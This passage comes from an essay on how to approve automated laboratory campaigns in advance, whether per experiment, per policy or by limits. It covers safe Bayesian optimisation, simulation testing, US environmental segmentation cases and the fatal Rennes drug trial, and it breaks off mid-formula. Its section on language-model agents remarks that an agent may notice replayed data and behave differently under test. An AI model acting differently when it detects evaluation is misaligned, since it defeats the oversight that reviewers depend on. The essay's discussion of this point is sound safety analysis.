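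Simulation can find faults that a description would miss. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, trained a network of this type to set the hourly feed of a simulated bioreactor, a tank of growing cells, for 14 hours. Its estimates of how the cells grow had errors about 30 per cent smaller than those from the best fixed feeding schedule. But in 10 of 5,000 simulated campaigns, misleading early readings led the policy to stop the pump, the nutrient ran out, and the estimates were poor. The researchers attributed this to too little training and found that more training fixed it. A reviewer who ran only 300 simulations would have a 55 per cent chance of seeing no such failure.

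A reviewer can learn little about how a policy will behave from the name of the method used to train it. *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training such policies on eight tasks, giving each method 12 hours on identical hardware, and no method was best on every task. On the task with hidden sources, one version of Deep Adaptive Design gained 5.7 nats, but it gained 14.3 when the network also received the number of the current run. So two laboratories could describe their training in nearly the same words and submit policies that behave very differently.

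Kerrigan and colleagues also found that a well-tuned fixed list did surprisingly well on several popular tasks. This is useful to a reviewer, who can see all of a fixed list in advance. A laboratory that wants approval for an adaptive policy could first report how much better the policy does in simulation than the best fixed list. If the difference is small, the laboratory may as well submit the list.

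### When the model is wrong

*Deep Adaptive Design* assumes that the real laboratory behaves like the simulated one, apart from the unknown θ. *Step-DAD* (2025) calls such policies "particularly vulnerable to model misspecification", because all their learning happens before the first real result. Its remedy is to retrain the policy during the campaign, which changes what the reviewer approved. How badly policies trained only in advance perform depends on what is wrong with the model.

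Barlas and Salako (2025), in *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design*, trained policies to find two hidden sources and then tested them with other numbers of sources. The policy that did best with two sources gained 11.8 nats, 4.4 more than random measurements. With five sources its lead shrank to 1.1 nats, mostly because random measurements gained more when there were more sources. The policy's own gain fell only to 11.4 nats, so it still performed fairly well with a number of sources it had not been trained on.

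Guo got a less comfortable result by adding errors to the predictions that the rule relies on. The table gives the share of simulated cases in which the campaign picked out the right explanation:

| Error in the predictions | Guo's rule | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 65% | 50% |

The rule withstood moderate errors, but its performance fell quickly as the errors grew. Someone who had tested it only up to 0.5 would have overestimated its performance above that level.

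A wrong model can also steer a campaign away from the evidence that would expose it. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, repeated the search for two sources but gave each reading a chance of being corrupt, which the model did not allow for. The standard adaptive method explored poorly and located neither source. A variant that gives less weight to suspicious readings found both. Callahan and Catanach (2026), in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, show that the experiments a wrong model ranks as most informative can produce confident but incorrect conclusions. A network trained on simulations to estimate unknowns from data may not report more uncertainty when reality differs from those simulations. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) warns that the network's estimates can then drift towards its training data, and that its stated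 uncertainty loses its usual meaning.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses the problem by choosing the experiment with the best worst case. A reviewer can take the simpler precaution of having the policy tested on a simulator written by somebody else, with different assumptions about heat and cooling. This would be a much better test even if the simulator were cruder, because if the team that trained the policy also tests it on the same model, the test won't reveal mistakes in that model.

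### A guarantee for every course

*Safe-SDL* called for research into limits that widen safely as results come in. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) had already published a method of this kind, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation that tries to find the best setting without ever testing an unsafe one. They evaluated it on artificial problems, film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

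For the reactor, take the safety margin to be 5 °C minus the mixture's rise above its set temperature. Every run must keep the margin at or above zero. SafeOpt starts from a few settings that somebody already knows to be safe. A surrogate model predicts the margin everywhere else, and the method calculates a cautious estimate:

lower bound = predicted margin − β × uncertainty

The optimiser may test a setting only if the lower bound on its predicted margin is at least zero. Each result reduces the uncertainty nearby, which may make more settings available. Suppose the model predicts a margin of 2.2 °C at 85 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.8 °C. If β is 2, the lower bound is 0.6 °C and the optimiser may test that setting, but if β is 3, the bound is −0.2 °C and it may not do so until further results raise the bound enough.

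The theory gives a value of β large enough that, with a probability of, for example, 95 per cent, the true margin is above the lower bound at every setting and every step of the campaign. If it is, no run is unsafe whichever course the campaign takes, so the reviewer doesn't need to know which of the 349,525 decision points will come up. Control barrier functions do something similar for the temperature within a single run. Sui and colleagues also prove that SafeOpt approaches the best setting it can reach safely, although a better one may lie beyond an unsafe region.

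*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the unknown system behaves. SafeOpt needs a starting set that really is safe, a limit on the noise, and a surrogate model of the right general type. It also needs a norm bound, which limits how sharply the margin can vary between settings. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that the method becomes overly cautious if this bound is too high and may run something unsafe if it is too low.

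Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that the guarantee has mostly been lost in software implementations. As far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the justified β with a convenient constant, usually 2, so the proof no longer applied. Their simulations show that the true function can then fall outside the supposed bounds even on fairly easy problems. Their own version calculates β properly, but it still needs the norm bound, and they know of no way to derive one from what engineers normally know about a machine. Stenger and colleagues likewise cite safety violations caused by wrong settings in the surrogate model.

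Researchers have since taken two approaches. The first is to estimate the norm from the results, as *PACSBO* does. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also proves safety for the algorithm that uses the estimate. The second is to replace the norm with something an engineer can judge. In LoSBO, an algorithm proposed by Fiedler and colleagues, safety depends only on limits on the measurement error and on how fast the margin can change from one setting to the next. β then affects only how well the search goes, so a chemist can adjust it freely.

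A reviewer should also check what the theorem covers. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), a later relative of SafeOpt, states its guarantee per iteration. A 99 per cent guarantee for each iteration could still leave an almost 10 per cent chance that something goes wrong within ten iterations.

### The guarantee applied to the reactor

LoSBO's kind of reasoning is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the chemist is willing to promise that the probe is right to within 0.3 °C, and that the mixture's rise grows by at most 0.2 °C for each extra degree of set temperature and at most 4 °C for each extra mole per litre. The largest possible rise at a new setting is then

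measured rise + 0.3 + 0.2 × (change in temperature) + 4 × (change in concentration)

The software permits the experiment if this comes to 5 °C or less, starting from any completed run.

| Experiment | Starting from | Largest possible rise (°C) | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C, 0.5 mol/L (run 3) | Run 1 | 0.2 + 0.3 + 6.0 = 6.5 | No |
| 93 °C, 1.0 mol/L | Run 5 | 2.1 + 0.3 + 2.6 = 5.0 | Yes |
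| 95 °C, 1.5 mol/L | Run 5 | 2.1 + 0.3 + 3.0 + 2.0 = 7.4 | No |

The rule would have blocked run 3, a jump of 30 °C that turned out to be harmless, and the campaign would have needed an extra run to reach that temperature. It would also block the optimiser's proposal for run 6, but it would let the chemist go straight to 93 °C at the concentration of run 5.

The chemist promised that the temperature rise would grow by no more than 0.2 °C per degree, over twice the growth between runs 4 and 5, which was less than 0.1 °C per degree. But a thermal runaway is a different kind of behaviour, and past its threshold the mixture may heat up by a hundred degrees or more. If the threshold at 1.0 mol/L happens to be 90 °C, no modest limit holds across it, and the software permits a run at 93 °C that wrecks the reactor. The proof would still be correct, because it assumed the chemist's promise, which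 turned out to be false.

Estimating the limit from data doesn't obviously help here, because five calm runs look much the same whether the threshold is at 90 °C or 120 °C. It would be better to apply the method to a quantity that changes gradually on the way to a runaway, such as the heat the reaction gives off as a share of what the coil can remove. This share passes smoothly through 100 per cent at the point where the cooling loses control, so a limit of 70 per cent would leave room for error. However, the share would have to be measurable. The guarantee also assumes that a setting that was safe once stays safe, but a fouled coil would change the share without any change in the settings.

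With the proof, the reviewer no longer has to think through the campaign's possible courses, but still has to judge a starting set and two or three numbers, each of which a chemist can examine and dispute. This is a real improvement for a reaction whose physics people understand reasonably well, though the numbers may be guesses if the reaction is entirely new.

### The argument from surprise

Laboratories run campaigns partly to find things that nobody expected, which suggests a general objection to approving a policy in advance. Reviewers spend most of their time on the likely results and least on how the policy would respond to an unlikely one, such as a discovery. They would then foresee the campaign's course least well when its results are most valuable or dangerous.

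The arithmetic supports the objector. Suppose every run has a 90 per cent chance of an ordinary result and a 10 per cent chance of a surprising one. Ten runs have 1,024 possible sequences of results. The 56 sequences with no more than two surprises account for 93 per cent of the probability, so a reviewer who studies those has covered nearly everything that is likely to happen. The other 968 sequences, which nobody has studied, share the remaining 7 per cent.

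Simulation has the same bias, since a branch with a probability of 1 in 1,000 comes up only about three times in 3,000 simulated campaigns. A policy trained on simulated histories also gets the least training on rare branches, so the policy and its reviewer tend to be weak on the same ones. The bioreactor failures followed rare early readings. *Sequential Design of Genetic Circuits Under Uncertainty With Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a milder case. Its policy generally did about as well as policies given the true values of the unknown quantities, but somewhat worse when those values were extreme, most clearly in one corner of their range.

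A surprising result need not lead to a surprising experiment. If the reactor unexpectedly yields 75 per cent at 65 °C, most optimisers will try more settings near 65 °C, which is about the safest thing they could do. A fixed temperature limit also works just as well on branches of the policy that nobody has read. Surprising results are therefore a concern mainly where the policy can respond to them with a hazardous experiment.

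The bias in simulation can also be partly corrected by starting simulations from rare histories instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. A reviewer can list 20 alarming histories, such as a yield that doubles or a temperature reading that stops changing, and start 300 simulated campaigns from each. These 6,000 campaigns examine the rare branches as thoroughly as the common ones, provided that the reviewer's list includes them.

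What this cannot cure is the effect of a surprise on the model itself. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong. Then a result arrives that has a probability of 1 per cent if the model is right and 20 per cent if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule the chance that the model is wrong becomes

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.51

The simulations and the proof both assumed that the model was correct. After one such result, the approval rests on assumptions that are as likely to be false as true, even on branches that the reviewer studied carefully. This seems a better reason to review the policy again than the number of unread branches. It suggests stopping the campaign for re-approval when a result falls outside the model's 99 per cent prediction range. If the model is right, about one in ten campaigns of ten runs will stop unnecessarily.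 If the model is wrong in the way that misled the search for two sources, the stop may come late, because the policy may keep choosing experiments whose results look normal.

### Language-model agents

All of this is harder when the policy is a language-model agent. Nobody can list its decisions in advance, and no theorem like SafeOpt's covers its choices, although software can enforce a rule like SafeOpt's on whatever the agent proposes. The agent may also respond differently to the same history, so each history needs more than one trial.

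Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would score reviewers on how well they predict an agent's experiments from its prompt, so the available evidence is indirect. The Toronto replay showed that a larger budget could turn a selective agent into one that worked through the plate in order, which few people would have guessed from the prompt. Qin and colleagues' agent changed its methods of analysis as it went along. The agents that did equally well with scrambled results suggest that some campaigns are easier to foresee. If an agent largely ignores its results, a reviewer can predict its experiments by running it once on invented data, but such an agent is hardly an adaptive policy.

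Replay is the most promising way to foresee what an agent will do, but researchers have not yet done it on the necessary scale. Even if nothing had gone wrong in any of the 23 simulated campaigns in Toronto, the failure rate could have been as high as 12 per cent, and those campaigns covered only one plate and one model. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 campaigns without a failure. At 20 seconds per choice, 3,000 campaigns of 48 rounds would take 33 days if run one after another, but they could run in parallel. Realism is the larger difficulty, because an agent can easily tell a stored measurement that comes back instantly from a real one that takes minutes, and it may behave differently if it notices.

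A laboratory could also leave the agent less to decide. The agent could propose the candidate explanations and the tests, a reviewer could approve both lists, and a rule like Guo's could choose among the tests. The reviewer could then foresee which experiments are possible and check each choice by arithmetic. But the rule works only from these lists, so if the true explanation is missing, the campaign will still end by favouring a wrong one.

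## Which risks each form of approval hides

A risk stays hidden when it depends on something the reviewer doesn't see before approval. Someone who approves a policy doesn't see what later happens in the laboratory. Someone who approves a single experiment doesn't see the rest of the campaign. Someone who approves limits doesn't know which of the permitted experiments will run, and may have left out a quantity that needed a limit.

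### What happens after the policy is signed

Suppose a robot tests dyes using shared tubes. The approved policy rinses the tubes with bleach when a sensor detects leftover colour, which happens after about one run in 20. It also adds acid when a mixture is too alkaline, which happens in about one run in 20. Each rule is sensible on its own, but bleach and acid together give off chlorine, a toxic gas. If the two events are independent, about 2 per cent of ten-run campaigns will include an acid run straight after a bleach rinse.

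Three hundred simulated campaigns would contain about seven such cases. The reviewer could still miss the danger, because a simulator written to predict colour doesn't calculate chlorine. A reviewer who approves each experiment could refuse the acid run, provided the history records rinses as well as experiments.

A campaign can also make a substance whose properties nobody knows. Suppose it combines 30 amines with 30 aldehydes in search of a better dye. The reviewer can read the safety data for the 60 starting materials, but there are 900 possible products, and chemists may never have made most of them. One might irritate the lungs or decompose violently when dry. Both forms of approval hide this risk, at least the first time. But a reviewer who approves each experiment and has seen one product decompose can refuse its close relatives, while a campaign run under a policy that records only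 colour will go on making them.

Limits on quantity can help even though nobody knows what the product will do. If a compound releases 5 kilojoules per gram, roughly as much as a powerful explosive, 10 milligrams of it release 50 joules, about the energy of a 5 kg weight falling one metre. Ten grams would release a thousand times as much. Such limits protect less against poisons, some of which are dangerous in milligram amounts.

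The laboratory also changes. Suppose a robot drops a vial of solvent overnight, and the policy's next command is to heat a plate beside the spill. The policy would give the same command if the bench were clean, because the history contains only settings and results. *PREVENT* (2025) warns that the usual distance and force sensors on laboratory robots don't detect small hazards such as spills, stray vials and contaminated gloves. A robot may also fail to detect that it has dropped a vial or that a vial is misplaced in a rack.

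*Safe-SDL* points out that ordinary laboratory safety assumes a trained person is there to deal with such problems. A policy approved on Monday afternoon, with a chemist at the bench, may still be running on Saturday night with nobody in the building. *Safe-SDL* proposes that software read the state of the laboratory and reserve the equipment before each operation, then confirm the state afterwards. *Chemist Eye* (2025), from the University of Liverpool, describes a camera system that looks for missing protective equipment, accidents involving people, and fires. A reviewer who approves each experiment from home needs something similar, since a proposal for 80 °C and 1.0 mol/L looks the same whether or not there is solvent on the bench.

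### A measurement that misleads the optimiser

Suppose the reactor's instrument estimates yield from how much light the product absorbs at one wavelength. Above 80 °C the mixture also forms a brown by-product that absorbs the same light, so a true yield of 40 per cent is measured as 75 per cent. The optimiser moves towards those conditions as it would towards a real improvement, and further runs there seem to confirm the result. A reviewer could check all of the optimiser's code without finding this problem.

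Harris, Vasudevan and Liu (2024), in *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments*, studied this kind of error at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A Bayesian optimiser normally needs one number per experiment, but many instruments produce a spectrum, so a small program reduces it to a number. In one of their examples, the program reports the wavelength of the tallest peak in the light a material emits. It gives 415 nanometres for one material and 418 for another, which are almost identical for the optimiser's purposes. The full spectra show that the materials are quite different, since one has a lopsided peak and the other has a second peak on the shoulder of its main peak.

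The Oak Ridge remedy is a second surrogate model that screens the raw data. Software scores each new spectrum by its similarity to a reference spectrum that the peak-finding program handles well. The second model learns how this score varies with the experimental settings and predicts it for untried settings. Where the predicted score is too low, the software sets the main optimiser's acquisition function to zero, so the optimiser chooses other settings.

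In a test on artificial spectra, Harris and colleagues added heavy noise to one part of the range. Over 50 steps, an ordinary optimiser ran many of its experiments there, which made its model of the true relationship less accurate. The version with the second model identified the noisy region and avoided it.

A reference spectrum is useful only if somebody knows beforehand what a good result looks like. When nobody does, the second model can learn from a person instead. In another test, the researchers distorted the spectra for settings between 0.3 and 0.6, and after every nine experiments a person scored the latest nine spectra from 1 to 10. From those scores, the model placed the distorted region between 0.3 and 0.59. On the reactor, a chemist who looked at nine spectra at a time might well notice the by-product's other peaks. Reviewing spectra in batches would take less work than approving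 every run. It would also be more effective than approving every run from a table of yields, because the false 75 per cent would look like a good result in the table.

Harris and colleagues designed the method to protect data quality. Its weakness as a safety measure is that a discovery may differ from the reference as much as a fault does, so the screen could steer the campaign away from both. Human scoring reduces that problem, but the scores then influence which experiments come next. A reviewer who approves such a system in advance is therefore also trusting the scorers' later judgement.

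### Risks that add up

A reviewer who approves experiments one at a time can make a sensible decision every time and still accept far too much risk overall. If each run independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 10 per cent over 100 runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and 63 per cent over 1,000. Few reviewers would accept a 63 per cent chance of an accident if they were asked to approve all 1,000 runs together.

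The total depends on the runs being independent. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the reactor has a cracked seal, which would fail in one run out of ten, and that a sound reactor never fails. The first run again has a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident. But over 1,000 runs the chance is only about 1 per cent, because the reactor is probably sound and will stay that way. The first proposal has the same estimated risk in both cases, so the reviewer needs to know where the risk comes from to work out the total.

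Approving each experiment separately can hide exposure that adds up across runs, even without an accident. If the vapour from one run gives a technician 0.5 per cent of the permitted daily dose, a robot that does 250 runs a day exposes them to 125 per cent of it, though no single proposal breaks the rule. The reviewer would notice if each proposal included a running total, but someone has to decide to keep one.

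Steps that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose the robot empties nitric acid into a waste bottle at the end of run 12, and ethanol into the same bottle at the end of run 41. Either liquid is acceptable there alone, but together they can react, give off gas and burst the bottle if it is closed. The reviewer of run 41 sees a proposal for a safe reaction that doesn't mention what is already in the waste bottle. Someone reviewing the whole policy could find the problem before run 1 from a list of reagents and a drawing of the tubing.

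### How environmental law treats a divided project

American courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. The agency often begins with a short assessment, and must write a full environmental impact statement if the effects may be significant. Developers therefore have a reason to divide a large project into parts that each look minor, a practice lawyers call segmentation.

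In a 1985 case summarised by AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials, the US Forest Service assessed a logging road without analysing the timber sales that were the reason for building it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the Forest Service.

The leading case on pipelines is the D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014). Between 2010 and 2013, a gas company upgraded the eastern part of a pipeline that runs from Pennsylvania to New Jersey, in four projects that added about 130, 7, 40 and 8 miles of new pipe. The energy regulator, FERC, reviewed each project separately and found that the third would have no significant impact. It did not consider the other three in that review, although the first was already under construction and applications for the second and fourth were pending. Environmental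 groups said that the third project cleared 265 acres of forest and that all four together permanently cleared 628.

The D.C. Circuit ruled that FERC had wrongly divided its review. The court considered whether the third of the four projects had logical end points and whether it was useful on its own. FERC argued that each project was useful because each had its own customer contracts. The judges answered that, by that reasoning, a company could submit a pipeline in hundred-yard pieces, with a contract for each. In fact, all the gas flowed through all four sections, and the first project had made the third much cheaper.

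The company also said that it did not know the other projects would follow when it began the first. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that FERC had to assess the whole upgrade once the connections were clear. If the projects had been a decade apart, they might have counted as independent.

That reasoning fits an adaptive campaign well. Nobody knows at run 1 what run 7 will be, so a reviewer can reasonably judge run 1 alone. By run 7 the reviewer can see the six earlier runs and should consider their combined effects. A laboratory that applied the test of independent usefulness strictly would have to treat almost every campaign as one project, because the reason for each experiment comes from earlier results.

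The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of a forest-thinning plan in *North Cascades Conservation Council v. United States Forest Service* (2025). After a wildfire, the Forest Service removed about 50,000 acres from the plan and made them a separate proposal. It then assessed the remaining land alone, even though it had already studied treatments for the whole area. The court required it to consider the combined effects.

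Four weeks later, the US Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) shifted the law in favour of agencies. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The agency noted in its 3,600-page impact statement that the railway might lead to more drilling and refining elsewhere, but did not fully analyse the effects. The Court held that an agency need not study separate projects, even foreseeable ones, and that judges should defer to its reasonable decisions about the scope of its review. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of Environmental Review Under NEPA* (2025), the ruling left a limited exception for projects closely connected in time and place, but judges should defer to the agency there too.

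The government also withdrew the general NEPA regulations on connected projects that the D.C. Circuit had relied on. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that the withdrawal became final in January 2026. It also describes a ruling that let FERC leave compressor replacements out of its review of a pipeline expansion. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted four segmentation claims in the 2025 cases it reviewed, and agencies won all four.

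Agencies can still lose in court, though *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a review of dozens of rulings up to June 2026 by the law firm WilmerHale, found that they won more than 80 per cent of the time. Their remaining weak points include leaving out an obviously adjacent project or failing to analyse combined effects at all. WilmerHale expects this risk to decline because many agencies' new procedures no longer expressly require that analysis.

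These changes are mostly about how closely judges should supervise agencies, and they don't make a divided project any less harmful. A laboratory reviewer, like an agency, decides how much to consider together, and the pipeline case is still the better guide for that decision.

### What the limits leave out

The same law also has something close to limits approval. The Forest Service sometimes approves types of treatment and their maximum extent first, then chooses the exact locations after field visits. In the North Cascades case, the Ninth Circuit allowed this for an area of at most 21,149 acres because the Forest Service had mapped the maximum effects of each treatment for each unit of land, though the court called the question close. The conservation group had wanted the plan split into four or five phases, with monitoring and a new approval between them. The Forest Service replied that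 this would roughly triple the time spent on analysis and implementation, and the judges agreed that the delay would make the plan ineffective.

The US District Court for the District of Montana rejected a similar plan in *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Forest Service* (2025). The plan allowed up to 56.8 miles of temporary roads in a forest where grizzly bears live. As its worst case, the Forest Service assumed that all the roads would exist at once. But the damage depends on where the roads go, because the bears' secure habitat consists of areas larger than 10 acres that are more than 500 metres from any motor route. A mile of road through the middle of such habitat removes about 400 acres, whereas a mile beside an existing road removes almost none. The judge held that the Forest Service had overlooked an important part of the problem, and Bloomberg Government's *Forest Service’s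 Logging Project Halted, Approach Ruled Unlawful* (2025) reports that he cancelled the project's approval.

In the reactor, stirring speed might play the same role as the road's location. Suppose the limits cover temperature, concentration and the number of runs, but the optimiser can vary the stirring freely. If it stirs slowly, the ingredients may separate, so little reacts and the temperature barely rises. When the stirring speeds up, the unreacted material can react all at once, even though no setting exceeded a limit. A reviewer of the individual run would at least have seen an unusual stirring speed in the proposal, and a reviewer of the policy would have seen stirring among the variables.

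### Where an optimiser spends its runs

Limits also leave open how often each permitted experiment will run. Suppose the reactor may run at any temperature from 40 to 85 °C in steps of 5 °C, with the concentration fixed. The runaway threshold is unknown and shifts slightly from run to run with the purity of the ingredients and the temperature of the cooling water. The chances in this table are invented:

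| Set temperature (°C) | Chance of a runaway per run | Runs if spread evenly | Runs the optimiser chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 65 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 70 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 75 | 0.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 80 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 85 | 3% | 1 | 6 |

The average permitted experiment has a 0.44 per cent chance of a runaway, and ten runs spread evenly have about a 4 per cent chance of at least one. But yield rises with temperature, so the optimiser quickly moves near the top of the temperature range and stays there. Its average run has a 1.9 per cent chance of a runaway, and its ten runs have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. A reviewer who judged the limits by the average permitted experiment would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

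The optimiser approaches the threshold because heat speeds up the reaction, which raises both the yield and the danger. This is probably common in chemistry, where conditions that make a reaction productive often make it harder to control.

Exploration can also push a campaign to the edges of the range of settings. Harris and colleagues simulated the growth of thin films with four settings and 50,625 possible combinations. A search that always chose the most uncertain combination "sampled the high-pressure region almost exclusively" and chose many points at the edges of the laser-energy range. After 200 runs, its model was less accurate than the one from random sampling. In the simulation, this behaviour wasted samples, but it would be dangerous if the hazards were at the edges.

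The reviewer can avoid the error by judging the limits by the most dangerous experiment they allow, which here has a 3 per cent chance of a runaway. Safe Bayesian optimisation can slow the climb if its assumptions hold.

### Who is responsible for an experiment nobody reviewed

Suppose run 6, at 95 °C and 1.5 mol/L, bursts the reactor. Under experiment approval, a reviewer approved that run, and an investigator can ask whether they should have refused it after the 2.1 °C rise in run 5. Under policy approval, the reviewer can truthfully say they never saw the experiment. Under limits approval, with a maximum of 100 °C and 2.0 mol/L, the reviewer permitted the run, but a program chose it.

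A reviewer who approved limits should answer for any experiment within them as if they had signed for it individually, because limits approval depends on every permitted experiment being acceptable. A reviewer who approved a policy had less opportunity to foresee the experiment that caused an accident. It seems fair to blame them if a few hundred ordinary simulations would have shown the reactor reaching 95 °C, and much less fair if the accident came from a reaction that nobody knew about.

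The environmental cases suggest that responsibility should also depend on control and knowledge. In the railway case, the US Supreme Court gave weight to the agency's lack of authority over drilling and refining. Similarly, a reviewer shouldn't be held responsible for a technician who disconnects the cooling without telling anyone. In the pipeline case, the regulator's duty grew as the connections between the projects became clear. In a laboratory, people who receive results during a campaign should take on more responsibility as warnings accumulate. If nobody receives them, whoever allowed the campaign to run unmonitored remains responsible.

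Approving each experiment can also hide the total risk of a campaign. Each of 1,000 approvals may be defensible even though nobody decided that a 63 per cent chance of an accident across all the runs was acceptable. Someone has to be responsible for the campaign as a whole, even when a reviewer checks every run.

The Montana plan was meant to settle responsibility by having specialists later check each treatment against a list of requirements before a designated official approved it. The conservation groups objected that the Forest Service was promising to comply later instead of complying. For the roads, the judge found that these later checks and approvals did not make up for the missing analysis. A laboratory could still use part of the idea by naming, before run 1, who is responsible for the limits, who is responsible for the policy, and who will watch the results and can stop the campaign.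 The employer may be legally liable for an accident in any case, but the staff would know who has to act on a warning.

### The risks compared

| Risk | Experiment approval | Policy approval | Limits approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous combination on a rare branch | Visible when it comes up, if the history lists every material | Hidden unless someone looks for that combination | Blocked if the limits name the combination |
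| Product with unknown properties | Hidden the first time | Hidden | Hidden, but a cap on quantity can reduce the harm |
| Changed state of the laboratory | Visible only to someone who can see the room | Hidden unless the policy checks the state | Hidden unless the limits cover the state |
| Faulty measurement | Visible in raw data, hidden in a table of yields | Hidden unless the policy screens raw data | Hidden |
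| Accident risk over many runs | Hidden without a running total | Visible if the reviewer knows the number of runs | Controlled if the limits cap the number of runs |
| Total exposure or waste | Hidden without a running total | Visible if the simulation adds it up | Controlled if the limits cap the total |
| Harmless steps that combine dangerously | Hidden if the steps are far apart | Visible if the reviewer traces materials between runs | Hidden unless the limits cover the combination |
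| Hazard in a quantity without a limit | Visible if the proposal includes the quantity | Visible if the policy varies the quantity | Hidden |
| Optimiser moving towards a hazard | Visible as the runs get closer | Visible in simulation | Hidden if the reviewer judges by the average experiment |

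## Two programmes approved in advance that went wrong

A reviewer who approves work in advance usually relies on a condition that stops the work if a bad result comes in. A drug trial in France and a US grant for coronavirus research both had such a condition. In the trial, it applied to raising the dose but not to giving more doses at the same level, and a man died. In the case of the grant, the funder and the researchers disagreed about whether a result had met the condition and whether the researchers had reported it in time.

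### The drug trial in Rennes

In June 2015 the French drug regulator, ANSM, authorised the first human trial of BIA 10-2474, a compound from the Portuguese company BIAL. The compound blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The research company Biotrial ran the trial in Rennes with healthy volunteers. One authorisation covered four stages: single doses of increasing size, single doses with food, daily doses for ten days, and a last stage to measure the drug's effects on the body.

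ANSM saw chemical, laboratory and animal data, and asked for more information on several points before it approved the trial. It did not see the daily doses, because the protocol didn't specify any. In *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, Bird, Bailey and colleagues compare the protocol with what Biotrial did. Under the protocol, the companies could choose the daily doses for the first four groups after considering safety and the "available" blood-level results from earlier groups. If those groups didn't reach the highest tolerable dose, they could add up to four more groups.

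Each group had eight volunteers, six on the drug and two on a placebo. The protocol advised against raising the dose further if at least four people in a group had severe drug-related reactions of the same kind. For changes in laboratory tests, vital signs or heart tracings, the threshold was six, which was everyone in the group who received the drug.

Suppose each person on the drug independently has the same chance of a severe reaction. The table shows how often rules with different thresholds would stop a group of six:

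| Chance of a severe reaction per person | Stop at 1 | Stop at 2 | Stop at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 47% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 88% | 58% | 7% |
| 50% | 98% | 89% | 34% |

The four-person rule would fail about two times in three to stop a drug that severely harmed half the people who took it. The real rule was weaker still, because it also required the reactions to be of the same kind. A rule that stops at a single reaction would halt about one group in nine on a harmless drug, if 2 per cent of volunteers fell ill for unrelated reasons. The two-person rule, which the 2017 European guideline uses for severe reactions, would rarely halt a group on a harmless drug but would still miss many dangerous drugs.

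The single doses went up to 100 mg. In the daily stage, two volunteers in the 10 mg group had disturbed vision, twice each. The companies' safety committee judged that the drug had not caused this and allowed a 20 mg group. The next group took 50 mg and started 18 days after the 20 mg group finished. That was too soon to use the 20 mg group's blood-level results, so the companies' latest results from daily dosing were from the 10 mg group.

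On 10 January 2016, the fifth day at 50 mg, one volunteer developed blurred vision and a severe headache and was in hospital by evening. At about eight the next morning, staff gave the rest of the group a sixth dose. The man was in a coma by late morning and died on 17 January. Four others in the group had serious adverse events.

The four-person rule could not have prevented that sixth dose, since it applied only to raising the dose for a later group. It would also have been too slow. If every hospital admission counts as a severe reaction, the group had one by the end of 10 January, three by the end of the 11th and five by the end of the 12th, so it reached four only after Biotrial had stopped dosing on the 11th.

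### What the French inspectors found

d’Autume and Duhamel (2016), in *Enquete sur des incidents graves*, investigated for the French social affairs inspectorate. They saw no reason to question the authorisation. The protocol broke no regulation or recommendation, and combining several stages was common practice. But they also concluded that it left the companies too much latitude to protect the volunteers properly. It set a threshold for "severe" events, meaning those that kept a volunteer from daily activities, but none for "serious" events, which include those that put someone in hospital. It also had no rule for stopping treatment within a group.

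They found three major failings after the first man went into hospital. Biotrial gave the sixth dose without asking how he was, although it had already accepted that the drug might be the cause. It told the other volunteers nothing about his condition and did not ask whether they still wanted to take part. Biotrial and BIAL did not inform the regulator until 14 January.

The inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel, say that Biotrial kept to the protocol before then. The statisticians, Bird and colleagues, say that the safety committee should have had the 20 mg group's blood-level results before it chose 50 mg. They seem to disagree about what the protocol meant by "available". If it required those results, the companies started too early, but if it required only whatever results had arrived, they could satisfy it however little they knew.

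### The review that a second application would have forced

Bird and colleagues argue that combining the single-dose and daily stages removed a review. If BIAL had applied separately for the daily stage, it would have had to show regulators the single-dose results to justify continuing. They argue that because one approval covered both stages, BIAL needed to provide a clear algorithm for moving from one to the other and for choosing each dose. Regulators already require such explicit rules for adaptive designs in later trials.

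The single-dose results would have been useful because a daily drug builds up in the body. The half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a dose. Companies normally aim to keep the peak under daily dosing below the level that single doses have already reached, and the largest single dose here was 100 mg. If the half-life stays constant and each dose enters the body at once, the amount present just after dose n is

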